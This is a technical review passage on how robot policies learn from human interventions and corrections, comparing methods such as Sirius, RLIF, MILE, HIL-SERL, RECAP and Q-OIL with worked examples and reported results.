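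The average is also over the calibration sets the supervisor might have collected. A set that happens to contain only easy situations makes the threshold too low. With nine examples and a 20 per cent error level, about one calibration set in ten gives a threshold that covers fewer than 63 per cent of new situations. To make this less likely, Ren and colleagues collected 400 examples and lowered the error level until 99 per cent of possible calibration sets would meet the target. A supervisor can then use the same threshold for many new situations, as long as they come from the same source as the examples.

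That condition fails when the robot moves to an unfamiliar kitchen. If the planner confuses the new cupboards, the correct option may score above 0.62, and so be missing from the prediction set the robot acts on, far more than 20 per cent of the time. The calculation does not detect this.

A policy that learns breaks the condition even if the kitchen stays the same, because the calibration scores describe the options that the old policy produced, and after training on corrections the policy proposes different movements. Yuan and colleagues therefore recalibrate after the policy has learned. TimelyDAgger also rebuilds its monitor and threshold before each new round of data collection, though it offers no guarantee. Recalibration takes human time. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step examples and about four hours for the multi-step version.

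Another remedy is to keep adjusting the threshold while the robot works. *PARTNR* (Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues, 2025) did this for a simulated arm that put coloured blocks into bowls. The policy rates every point in the image as a place to grasp, and the robot asks for help when the best point's share of the rating is below a threshold that starts at 0.5. When told to pick up the red block, for example, the robot asks for help if the policy gives 0.45 to that block and 0.39 to an orange one. After each decision, the computer calculates the sensitivity over the last 50 decisions, which is the share of those needing help on which the robot asked for it. It then adjusts the threshold in proportion to the gap between the sensitivity and a target of 0.9. *ASKDAGGER* (2025) describes a similar gate that can track sensitivity, specificity (the share of decisions not needing help that the robot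 makes alone) or a minimum success rate.

PARTNR adjusts its threshold slowly. With 9 correct requests and 3 missed ones among the last 50 decisions, the sensitivity is 0.75, and Luijkx and colleagues' settings move the threshold by 0.00075 per decision. At that rate, a change of 0.1 would take more than 130 decisions. After 1,500 demonstrations, PARTNR's policy succeeded 78.3 per cent of the time on tasks with colours missing from its initial training, compared with 16.7 per cent for a policy trained only in advance. But half of PARTNR's demonstrations came during practice, which included the new colours, so the result mostly reflects the fresh data and doesn't isolate the threshold's effect.

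Measuring sensitivity also requires someone to notice when the robot should have asked for help but did not. PARTNR records a missed request only when the teacher corrects an action that the robot took without asking. If the teacher looks away, missed requests go uncounted and sensitivity appears to improve, which makes the threshold less reliable.

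## What a robot learns from being corrected

When an intervention ends, the computer has a recording of the whole attempt, and the designer must choose what the policy should learn from each part. Suppose one attempt to thread the ring lasts 100 steps.

- In steps 1 to 45, the policy carries the ring to the peg.
- In steps 46 to 60, the policy lowers the ring at a tilt, one edge catches, and the arm keeps pressing.
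- In steps 61 to 75, a person takes over and lifts, levels and lines up the ring.
- In steps 76 to 100, the policy lowers the ring onto the peg and finishes.

HG-DAgger trains the policy to copy the 15 human steps and discards the other 85, but those hold information too. The person watched the policy carry the ring without intervening, took over only at step 61, and was content to hand control back at step 76. The attempt also succeeded, although the policy would probably have failed alone.

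### Giving corrections more weight

Corrections make up only 15 per cent of the recording, so a policy cloned from all of it mostly learns to repeat its earlier behaviour, including the pressing in steps 46 to 60. Weighted behaviour cloning gives each step a weight w and trains the policy π to maximise the average of w·log π(a | s), where s is the state and a is the recorded action. A step with a weight of 2 counts as if it appeared twice in the data, and a step with a weight of 0 has no effect.

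*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* introduced Intervention Weighted Regression, which gives corrections half of the total weight, however few there are, and all other steps the other half. Sirius, the method in *Robot Learning on the Job*, also gives corrections half of the total weight but divides the rest by type of data. Demonstrations keep their original share. The 15 steps before each takeover get a weight of 0, on the reasoning that a person who steps in has just seen the policy do something wrong. The policy's other steps get whatever is left. The researchers chose 15 steps because their operator took about two seconds to react, during which the robot performed about 15 actions.

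The weight of each kind of step is its intended share divided by its actual share. In a training set of 2,000 steps, made up of four 100-step demonstrations and 16 rollouts like the one above, the weights are as follows.

| Kind of step | Share of the data | Weight in Intervention Weighted Regression | Weight in Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 0.57 | 1 |
| Policy's ordinary steps (1–45 and 76–100) | 56% | 0.57 | 0.54 |
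| Steps just before a takeover (46–60) | 12% | 0.57 | 0 |
| Corrections (61–75) | 12% | 4.17 | 4.17 |

Under Intervention Weighted Regression, pressing down on a caught ring counts for as much as a step of a demonstration. Sirius removes it.

The researchers compared the two methods on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut over a column and hanging a tool, and on two physical tasks, inserting gears and packing a coffee pod. Each of the three rounds ended when the operator had supplied a third as many correction steps as there were initial demonstration steps. After the last round, Sirius had the highest autonomous success rate on all four tasks. The researchers reported that it beat the best earlier methods by 8 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent on the physical robot. The physical result comes from one trained policy per method and 32 attempts at each task. Operators had to intervene less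 as the rounds went on, and the reduction was larger with Sirius.

The researchers also removed the special weights one at a time, using data from the first round in simulation. Performance fell when they stopped giving corrections extra weight, when they stopped protecting the demonstrations' share, and when they gave the steps before a takeover the same weight as ordinary ones. Performance was best when corrections made up half of the total. The researchers suspect that a larger share leaves too little variety in the training data.

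To test storage limits, the researchers kept only 500 rollouts, about 15 per cent of the data in the nut task and 30 per cent in the tool task, discarding those with the fewest interventions first. The resulting policies did as well as those trained on all the data, or better, and training converged in half the time. Rollouts the policy completed without intervention were therefore mostly dispensable for training.

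### Why corrections alone made a policy worse

Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, found limits to this emphasis on corrections when they taught a two-armed robot to fold a cardboard box. Their general policy, pretrained on a large collection of teleoperated tasks, could not fold the box at all. They then collected ten more hours of demonstrations under a stricter procedure meant to make operators fold in similar ways. After training on these, the policy still reached only 24 per cent. It had learned the order of the folds but struggled with the small adjustments between them.

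Operators then watched the policy fold boxes, and when it struggled they took over and finished the box themselves. Each round produced 1 to 1.5 hours of recordings. Corrections made up about 30 per cent of the recordings in the first round and 15 per cent in the second. Allshire and colleagues call the corrections crucial to good performance. They chart the improvement in average progress but don't state the final figure in the text. They also thought more demonstrations would have helped but would cost too much to collect for every task, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of data improves the policy more per hour.

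The best training mixture drew 80 per cent of its data from the previous round, 10 per cent from the new corrections and 10 per cent from the rest of the new rollouts. Each correction step in the second round's recordings therefore counted 5.7 times as much as any other step in them, the ratio that Intervention Weighted Regression would give for a rollout with 15 per cent corrections. This mixture did better than training on whole rollouts without extra weight or on the corrections alone.

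Training on corrections alone made the policy worse, and Allshire and colleagues trace part of the problem to the background. The operators recorded the demonstrations inside a cage with white walls and the corrections without it. In the ring task, this would mean that every image of an open room showed a ring that needed correcting. The policy could learn to lift and level whenever it saw an open room, even if the ring was already level. Including the rest of each rollout in training breaks this link because it shows ordinary lowering in the same open room. Recording everything in the same surroundings would remove this cue, but corrections always start from unusual positions, so other accidental cues may remain.

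### When nobody intervenes

Sirius copies steps 1 to 45 and 76 to 100 with a reduced weight, which assumes that a policy's action is worth repeating if nobody stopped it. Expert Intervention Learning, a 2020 method by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, makes the weaker assumption that a step without an intervention was good enough, though not necessarily the best choice. The method learns a value function and requires it to rate those steps on the acceptable side of a threshold. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) write in *OOPSIERECOVER* that the method treats the steps before a takeover as implicit negative evidence.

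The distinction matters at step 30, where the person might have carried the ring a little higher but saw no reason to interfere. Copying the step teaches the policy to hold the ring at exactly the height the robot used. A rule that only requires an acceptable rating lets the policy change the height later, for instance if the corrections point to a better approach to the peg.

### The takeover as a penalty

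RLIF, a reinforcement-learning method from 2023, gives the policy a reward of −1 when a person intervenes and 0 at every other step, so nobody has to write a reward function for a task such as threading rings.

In the example, the −1 falls on step 60, and reinforcement learning spreads it backwards to the steps that led there. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the values at steps 60, 46 and 1 are −1, −0.23 and −0.002. With a discount of 0.99, they are −1, −0.87 and −0.55, so an action 59 steps before the takeover would carry more than half of the blame. The discount therefore reduces the blame gradually for earlier steps, whereas Sirius uses a fixed cutoff. From step 61 onwards, every value is 0 because no further intervention follows.

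Because the penalty depends on when the person steps in, not on what they do next, the person must be able to recognise trouble but need not be good at threading the ring. A clumsy correction that eventually frees the ring does no harm here, whereas HG-DAgger would copy it. But the method depends on good timing, because a needless takeover produces the same −1 as a justified one. The penalty also gives the policy an incentive to avoid being interrupted, which a later section discusses.

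Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, objects that a uniform penalty loses information about what the person did and what they were trying to achieve. The recording contains −1 whether the ring was in danger of breaking or the person was only impatient.

### Modelling the decision to intervene

MILE, a method presented in 2025 by Bıyık's group at the University of Southern California, tries to recover some of this information by using a model of how people decide to step in. In USC's example, a robot moves quickly towards a glass on a countertop. Most people will intervene if the glass is full of water, but fewer will if it is empty, even though the robot moves the same way. They are reacting to what they expect the robot to do next and how bad the result would be.

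In simplified form, the model gives the probability of an intervention as

Φ(log p_H − log p_R − c),

where p_H is the probability that the person's own way of doing the task gives to the action they have in mind, p_R is the probability that it gives to the action they expect from the robot, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The full model averages over the actions that the person might choose and those they might expect.

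Suppose that at step 60, p_H is 0.6 for lifting the ring, p_R is 0.01 for pressing on, and c is 2. The logarithms of p_H and p_R differ by 4.09, and the probability of a takeover is 98 per cent. At step 30, the person might give 0.5 to a slightly higher path and 0.4 to the robot's path, which makes the probability of a takeover 4 per cent. If stepping in takes more effort, so that c is 4, the probability at step 60 drops to 54 per cent, so a person who has to cross the room to reach the controls may let the arm press on a caught ring.

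The computer fits two neural networks to the whole recording, one for the person's way of doing the task and one for what the person expects from the robot. Step 30 affects both because the person did not intervene, which is evidence that the movement they expected from the robot was not much worse than their own. After training, the robot uses only the first network.

In one test, a physical robot had to put an octagonal block through the matching hole of a wooden box. Its initial policy could not complete the task, and it received no demonstrations. After four rounds of interventions it succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while the other methods improved little. The researchers also asked ten people to supervise the robot and tested whether the model could predict when they would step in. These people were in control about 30 to 40 per cent of the time, so a predictor that always predicted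 no intervention would be right 60 to 70 per cent of the time. The model did better than that predictor, and better than a neural network trained directly on earlier interventions. Ten people on one task is a small sample, but few methods in this area have had their assumptions about supervisors tested.

### Credit for a rescued attempt

Many methods also train a value function on whether the attempt succeeded. The attempt in the example succeeded only because a person rescued it. If the computer labels all 100 steps as part of a success, the value function learns that pressing on a caught ring leads to a threaded ring. If the attempt had failed after step 75, labelling every step as part of a failure would have wrongly penalised the person's sensible corrections. In the Sirius experiments, every attempt ended in success because a person was there to help, and a standard reinforcement-learning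 method trained on those recordings failed to learn useful values.

*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the outcome label only to the policy's steps after the last intervention. In the example, steps 76 to 100 get the label "success". Steps 1 to 60 get no label, since nobody knows how the attempt would have ended without help. The policy learns to copy the human's actions in steps 61 to 75. If nobody intervenes, every step gets the label.

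The labelled steps train p, an estimate of the chance of success. A separate estimate, V, predicts the number of steps still needed, written as a negative number. V learns only from successful stretches, including successful corrections. If V is perfectly calibrated, it is 0 at step 100, −24 at step 76 and −39 at step 61. The computer then compares each state with the next.

- A_v is the change in the log odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)).
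- A_e is the change in V minus 1. It is 0 when a step brings the end exactly one step closer and −1 when the step makes no progress.

Successful policy steps are weighted in training by g = 1 + tanh((1 − p)·A_v + p·A_e), which lies between 0 and 2. Here p is the chance of success, A_v reflects the change in that chance, and A_e reflects progress towards the end of the task. When success is in doubt, the formula favours steps that make it likelier, and when success is nearly certain, it favours speed. For example, a step that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 and brings the end one step closer has an A_v of 0.41 and an A_e of 0, so its weight is 1.20. If success is already 95 per cent likely and the robot spends a step hovering over the peg, A_v is 0, A_e is −1 and the weight is 0.26. Failed policy steps receive a weight of 0. Demonstrations and corrections start with a weight of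 1, and in later training corrections also receive g.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on a two-armed robot, running each policy 50 times on each task. The starting policy had learned from 200 demonstrations of each task. The "equal mix" policy trained half on demonstrations and half on corrections, leaving out the steps the robot took on its own.

| Task | Starting policy | After the first phase | Best later policy | Equal mix |
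|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a pouch and zip it | 36% | 60% | 92% | below the starting policy |
| Open a paper bag and insert a bottle | 44% | 78% | 88% | not below the starting policy |
| Pack three items and pull a drawstring | 12% | 22% | 38% | below the starting policy |

The equal mix's poor results are consistent with the box-folding experiment. Fang and colleagues attribute the poor results to a bias towards the states in which interventions happen. Corrections also make up half of the total in Sirius, but the other half includes the policy's ordinary steps, which may be why the same share worked there.

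The full method's gains are large on two tasks. On the drawstring task, the first phase raised successes only from 6 to 11 in 50, a difference that could be due to chance, and the figures for the best later policy come from picking the best of several versions. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the labelling rule. The closest comparison method uses a single value estimate and a hard filter adapted from RECAP, a reinforcement-learning method covered in the next section, and it differs from the full method in how it weights steps as well as how it labels them.

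How the operators worked also casts doubt on how much the rule mattered. They usually took over in about half of the failing attempts and completed the task themselves. The policy took no steps after the intervention in those attempts, so the rule labeled nothing. Its main effect was probably to keep the value function from learning that the steps before a rescue led to success, rather than to add examples of success after one.

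### Corrections with a stated reason

The 15 human steps show how to free this ring from this peg. They don't show whether the person cared about the tilt, the speed or the distance from the peg, and a policy that copies them may fail when the peg moves. In OopsieRecover, the method of Bahety and colleagues, the person supplies that information after each intervention by describing the problem in a sentence, such as "keep the ring level while lowering it", and assigning the correction to a type. The computer then builds a rule that chooses among the movements proposed by the VLA that controls the robot, and the VLA itself does not change.

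1. A vision-language model uses the images and the sentence to find the relevant objects, here the ring and the peg. The computer tracks each as a set of points in three dimensions.
2. The vision-language model writes a small program that computes gate × (correction cost + λ × task cost). The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. In the example, it could be 1 when the ring is just above the peg, and the correction cost could be the tilt in degrees. The task cost favours movements that keep the task going, and λ sets how much it matters.
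3. The computer sets a threshold at the lowest value that gate × correction cost reached, while the gate was open, in the steps just before the takeover. If the tilt rose from 4 to 12 degrees over steps 46 to 60, the threshold is 4.
4. The computer checks that the average score was higher before the takeover than during the correction, and higher than in the policy's steps after it. It also checks that the score passed the threshold before the takeover. If either check fails, the vision-language model revises the program.
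5. In later attempts, whenever the score passes the threshold, the VLA proposes several movements, the computer predicts how each would move the points, and the robot performs the one with the lowest cost.

This uses every part of the recording except steps 1 to 45. Steps 46 to 60 show what to avoid, and the correction and the policy's later steps show better behaviour. The threshold check is easy to pass because the threshold is the lowest score from those same steps, so it mostly detects programs whose gate never opened. Comparing the averages is a stronger test, but a wrong explanation can still pass it. If the person also moved the ring more slowly, a program that penalises speed would fit the recording as well as one that penalises tilt, and the sentence would be the only way to tell them apart.

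Bahety and colleagues tested OopsieRecover on three simulated kitchen tasks, with five to eight corrections per task, and compared it with retraining the VLA on the same corrections in the manner of HG-DAgger. Retraining helped when the scene was identical to the one in which the person had intervened, but not when objects moved or the kitchen changed. OopsieRecover kept its advantage in both cases. On three tasks with a physical robot, its average progress through the task was 61.0 per cent, compared with 35.1 per cent for the next-best method. In a test with a coffee mug, it reached 84 per cent success after eight corrections, while retraining reached 28 per cent with at least as many.

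These comparisons favour a method designed for few examples, because a handful of corrections is very little data for retraining a large network. In another test, a program based on one correction prevented a collision with a coffee machine's steam handle in all ten new scenes. This is encouraging, but a program with a true success rate of 74 per cent would do the same about one time in twenty. The programs cannot represent contact forces, so they cannot express a rule such as "press more gently", and the robot can only choose from movements that the VLA proposes.

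### Whether people intervene because the robot is wrong

All of these methods except plain copying use the moment of the takeover as evidence, and most also use the absence of a takeover. The table shows what each method uses from the example.

| Method | Steps 1–45 | Steps 46–60 | Steps 61–75 | Steps 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | ignored | ignored | copied | ignored |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | copied, low weight | copied, low weight | copied, high weight | copied, low weight |
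| Sirius | copied, low weight | removed | copied, high weight | copied, low weight |
| Expert Intervention Learning | good enough | not good enough | copied | good enough |
| RLIF | little blame | most of the blame | no penalty | no penalty |
| MILE | expected action tolerable | expected action increasingly doubtful | copied, with the choice to step in | expected action tolerable |
| Fang and colleagues | no label | no label | copied | labelled a success |
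| OopsieRecover | not used | shows the fault | shows the remedy | should score better than the fault |

These readings hold if people intervene when the robot goes wrong, and for that reason. The evidence suggests that this is only roughly true.

Reaction time is the most obvious problem. The 15 steps that Sirius deletes match its operator's average delay. At the same pace, the 2.72-second average from the studies of automated driving is about 20 steps, so a supervisor with that delay would leave about five bad steps in the data for the policy to copy. With a supervisor who reacts in one second, Sirius would delete seven or eight good steps. Each task in the Sirius experiments had only one operator, and the researchers acknowledge that the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk.

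People also step in when nothing has gone wrong yet, as the glass of water shows. The robot's approach may have been good, and the person took over because a mistake would have had serious consequences. RLIF would penalise that approach, and Sirius would delete it. This can be useful if the designer wants a robot that moves cautiously near full glasses, but only if the robot's cameras show whether the glass is full. Otherwise, the policy receives contradictory lessons about the same movement.

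The absence of an intervention is even weaker evidence. A learner that took the Tempe operator's inaction as approval would have counted most of the car's approach to the woman as good driving. Even Sirius's cutoff would have removed only the last two seconds. Fang and colleagues' operators deliberately left about half of the failing attempts alone. Their method can handle this because it uses the outcomes of unassisted attempts, while a method that relies only on interventions cannot.

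MILE accounts for mistaken expectations and the effort of stepping in, but it treats that effort as constant. Stepping in probably takes more effort late in a long shift, and a supervisor's attention falls as the policy improves. A model that leaves out these changes will treat a tired person's missed interventions as signs of satisfaction with the robot.

A simulator can directly measure how often the assumption fails. It can restore the state at step 60 and let the policy continue many times without help. If the ring comes free in 40 of 100 continuations, the takeover was a reasonable precaution but poor evidence that each preceding step was a mistake. The designer could then use the measured failure rate to set the size of the penalty or the number of steps to discard.

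## Reinforcement learning with a person ready to take over

A policy that copies its corrections perfectly will free a caught ring just as the person did, with the same speed and hesitations. Reinforcement learning can do better because it scores movements by their results, so it can favour a quicker way of levelling the ring even if nobody demonstrated it. Getting started is difficult, though. If the only reward is 1 for a threaded ring, a policy that has never threaded one receives 0 for everything it tries, which gives it no basis for preferring one movement to another. It also keeps pushing the ring into the peg during these attempts.

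A person on standby helps with both problems, by taking the robot past a step it would rarely get through by chance and by stopping a movement before it bends the peg. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on three tasks in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Without demonstrations or corrections, their system never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it inserted a memory card in 48 per cent of trials, never fitted a panel to a car dashboard, and always flipped an object in a pan. With corrections and only 20 to 30 initial demonstrations, it succeeded every time on all three tasks. One would expect corrections to matter least for the pan flip, because it is a single fast motion in which a person can hardly step in.

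### HIL-SERL

Luo and colleagues call their system HIL-SERL. Applied to the ring, the procedure would be as follows.

1. The operator drives the robot to collect about 200 examples of a threaded ring and 1,000 of an unthreaded one. This takes about five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart from the camera images, usually with more than 95 per cent accuracy.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the computer stores them in a demonstration buffer.
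3. The policy practises. The classifier gives a reward of 1 when it detects a threaded ring and 0 otherwise.
4. The operator takes over with a SpaceMouse when the robot is stuck or heading for a position it cannot recover from.
5. The computer stores every step in a second buffer, and also copies the corrections into the demonstration buffer.
6. While the robot works, a separate process trains the networks, drawing half of each batch from each buffer, and regularly sends the robot an updated policy.

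Storing corrections twice gives them extra weight. Suppose the second buffer holds 30,000 steps, 1,500 of them corrections, and the demonstration buffer holds 2,500 demonstration steps and the same 1,500 corrections. The computer then draws each correction step 8.5 times as often as a step the policy took alone. In Sirius, extra weight makes the policy copy the corrections more closely. In HIL-SERL, corrections train a value function Q(s, a), and the policy shifts towards actions with high Q-values.

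The target for Q at each step is the reward plus γ·Q(s′, a′), where γ is a discount factor, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the current policy would choose there. This partly solves the problem of crediting the policy's mistakes when a person rescues the attempt. Suppose the policy presses on a caught ring at step 60 and the person lifts it at step 61. The target for step 60 depends on what the policy would have done at step 61, and if it would have kept pressing, the value stays low even though the attempt succeeded.

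The protection is weak early in training, when Q cannot yet distinguish good actions from bad ones. Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeated long interventions that end in success, because these make Q too optimistic and can destabilize training. They found that policies improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. In tasks with contact, a controller also makes the arm behave like a spring and limits how far each command can pull it, so a random movement into the table does less damage.

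#### Training time, success and speed

The main comparison was with HG-DAgger, which received the same number of practice attempts and a comparable number of interventions. Corrections are impractical for the pan flip and for whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, so those tasks were compared with policies cloned from 200 and 50 demonstrations respectively. Most results come from 100 trials per task. The table shows a selection of the results.

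| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Mount a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Push a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fit a dashboard panel with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
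| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip out a Jenga block | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | not given | not given |
| Average of all tasks | | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 | 5.4 |

Every task except the timing belt took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. A hundred successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, but the comparison with imitation still holds.

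The policy learns to work faster because future rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is worth 0.37 and one 50 steps away is worth 0.61, so finishing sooner gives a higher return. Imitation learning does not reward speed, since it trains the policy to copy even slow demonstrations. Luo and colleagues describe the speeds reached with reinforcement learning as superhuman, but the table compares the robot's times with those of an imitation policy, not a person.

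They also investigated why the policy was reliable. For each state in the memory-card task, they added small random changes to the policy's action and measured how much Q varied. High variation marks a critical state, where a slightly different movement can greatly lower the expected return. As training went on, the robot's paths narrowed into a funnel leading to the slot, and the critical states lay inside it. The HG-DAgger policy's paths stayed more spread out. These results fit the account of compounding error.

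### RECAP and π∗0.6

HIL-SERL trains a small network for one task at a time. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, wanted to improve a VLA that already performs many tasks. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called RECAP and the model it produces, also named π∗0.6. The robot collects several hundred attempts before the computer retrains the models on everything gathered so far, rather than learning while it works. The cycle can repeat.

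People watch some of the robot's attempts and take over when necessary. They also label every attempt as a success or a failure. Each step has a reward of −1, and an attempt labeled a failure gets a large additional penalty at the end. A value function V learns to predict the total remaining reward from the camera images and the instruction, so when an attempt is going well, V is minus the number of steps left.

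The computer then asks whether each action made things better than V expected. It calculates the advantage

A = (sum of the rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now).

The robot acts 50 times a second, so the 50 steps used to calculate the advantage take one second. Suppose V is −400 as the arm carries the ring and −330 a second later. The advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, which means the arm is 20 steps ahead of the expected pace. If the ring catches and V instead falls to −420, the advantage is −50 − 420 + 400 = −70.

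An action counts as an improvement if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which is generally set so that about 40 per cent of the actions in the rollouts pass. For folding T-shirts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, only about 10 per cent passed. In *advantage conditioning*, the policy trains on all of the data, good and bad, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" included in its input. When the robot is running, the input always contains "Advantage: positive". The network can therefore learn from a clumsy movement without learning to repeat it, whereas weighted copying would mostly discard that movement. On the T-shirt task, weighted copying from the same data produced a reasonable success rate but a much slower policy.

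Corrections always receive the label "positive", regardless of V's estimate. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts always give good corrections. But they acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task, that the quality of corrections varies even among experts, and that corrections cannot improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. They use corrections to remove large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find by itself, and rely on the robot's own practice for refinement.

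Credit for rescued attempts also remains a problem. V learns the average outcome in data that can include these attempts, so some of the actions that led to a caught ring may pass the threshold.

#### Laundry, coffee and boxes

Amin and colleagues measured throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, which falls if the robot is slow or unreliable. The baseline was the same model trained on demonstrations of the task, before any practice.

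| Task | Time limit | Practice data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Throughput up about 50%, success above 90% |
| Fold 11 kinds of laundry, measured on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 attempts alone, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 attempts alone, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, success above 90% |
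| Fold, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 s | Two rounds of 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled after an initial drop, success about 90% |

These are the developer's own measurements, and the data behind them took a lot of work to collect. The espresso task alone took 843 recorded attempts on top of the demonstrations, and a person took over in about half of them.

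In another test, the robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which it often failed. After two rounds it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Amin and colleagues present this as learning without intervention data, but their appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice alone.

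They also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight, which shows endurance but is weak evidence of reliability. If each attempt took the full 200 seconds allowed, the robot would make 234 attempts in that time, and a 90 per cent success rate would still leave about 23 failures, such as a spilled coffee or a dropped filter holder. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the system isn't fully autonomous. People still judge the outcomes, intervene, and reset the scene between attempts. The robot also explores very little on its own, since it tries new solutions only through the randomness of its policy and what people show it.

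### When the corrections are flawed

The assumption that a correction is always good is least plausible for a humanoid robot. *ROVE* (2026), by researchers at XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes a takeover on a humanoid with two dexterous hands. A supervisor pauses the policy. An operator in a motion-capture suit sees the robot's view through a headset, tries to match its pose, then takes control of its whole body. The operator has little sense of touch, and the robot's joints don't correspond exactly to a human's. Even skilled operators begin by hesitating, pulling a hand back or fumbling from a position close to failure. The researchers call this the adaptation stage, and the recovery begins only after it.

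ROVE keeps RECAP's penalty of 1 per step but adds a penalty of 500 at the end of the adaptation stage, as though the attempt had failed there. If a humanoid's operator spent steps 61 to 66 of the ring example getting oriented, everything up to step 66 would look bad and only the recovery would look good. ROVE then scores every action, including the person's, and labels only the top 30 per cent as positive. The researchers' implementation of RECAP, used for comparison, labelled everything after the adaptation stage as positive.

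ROVE also changes how the value function is trained, giving more weight to errors when the outcome is above the current estimate than when it is below. Suppose half of the recorded attempts from a state ended in a quick recovery worth −100 and half in a failure worth −600. An average would give −350, although a better policy could achieve −100. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the estimate is −150. The value function can also be trained on videos of people doing the task, because it needs only images, not robot actions.

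After three rounds of practice and correction, success at wiping marks from a whiteboard rose from 45 to 80 per cent of 20 trials, and success at putting bread in a toaster rose from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent of 30. HG-DAgger, trained on the same interventions, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and it often hesitated as its teachers had. In a separate whiteboard test, placing the penalty at the moment of takeover instead of after the adaptation stage lowered success from 65 to 50 per cent. The difference is only three trials out of 20, but it is consistent with the other results.

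#### Corrections as hints

Poor corrections also occur with robots other than humanoids. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks and collected about 200,000 steps. The people's corrections were worse than the actions of a well-trained policy and worse than demonstrations from similar people. Some of the difference was stylistic. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left where the robot had learned to grasp it from the right.

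People in the pilot study tended to take over when progress had stalled over the preceding steps. The robot's action was about as good in those states as in the states where they didn't intervene. Many simulated supervisors, including some in the experiments described earlier, instead take over as soon as the robot's action differs too much from the expert's. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor that is more likely to step in when V has risen by less than a set amount over the last k steps. Six learning algorithms ranked in the same order with this supervisor as in trials with real people. Six is a small sample, and they tuned the rule on human data, but the result casts doubt on rankings obtained with simulated supervisors that react to single actions.

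Their method, Q-OIL, treats a correction as a hint about where to explore, and gives the robot a small bonus for each step in which a person is in control. With a bonus of 0.1, a discount of 0.99 and 15 steps of correction, the discounted bonuses add up to about 1.4, more than the reward of 1 for threading the ring. If Q-OIL used an ordinary value function, that sum would be passed back to step 60, and the policy would learn to press on caught rings because pressing brings help.

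Q-OIL therefore trains two value functions. One learns only from the task reward. The other adds the bonus for the present step but uses the first to estimate future value, so the bonus does not spread to earlier steps. The policy follows the second function and also does some imitation of the corrections. As interventions become rarer, bonus steps make up a smaller share of the data and the two functions converge. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than competing methods, in simulation and on real robots.

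#### Following people where they agree

In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a different property of corrections. People may be consistent about one part of a movement and careless about another. Several operators freeing the ring might all lift it by the same amount but turn the wrist in different ways. A robot that copied the average would learn the lift and a meaningless turn.

BEE leaves a pretrained VLA unchanged and trains a small network to adjust its actions. A second network, the correction model, learns how a person would change each action the VLA proposes, and how much such changes vary along each dimension. Training then tries to keep

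ρ = (1/D) · Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)²/σᵢ²

below 0.3, where D is the number of dimensions, aᵢ is the robot's action in dimension i, hᵢ is the predicted human action and σᵢ is the predicted spread of the corrections. Take two joints with spreads of 0.2 and 0.6. If the robot departs from the predicted human action by 0.2 in both, the joints contribute 1 and 0.11, ρ is 0.56, and training pulls the robot back. If it departs by 0.2 only in the second joint, ρ is 0.06 and the robot is free to look for something better. The example is realistic, since in a phone-charging task the spread of the corrections differed about threefold between the joints of one arm.

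Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with RLT and DSRL, giving each method the same number of robot attempts. Like BEE, RLT trains a small network on top of a frozen VLA, but it treats all dimensions of a correction alike. DSRL steers a frozen VLA and cannot use corrections.

| Task | VLA before practice | DSRL | RLT | BEE | Human control during practice, RLT | Human control during practice, BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
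| Plug in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
| Hang up a snack packet | 0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
| Align a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.3% | 65.3% |
| Put a bowl on a plate, simulated | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% | 26.2% | 27.4% |
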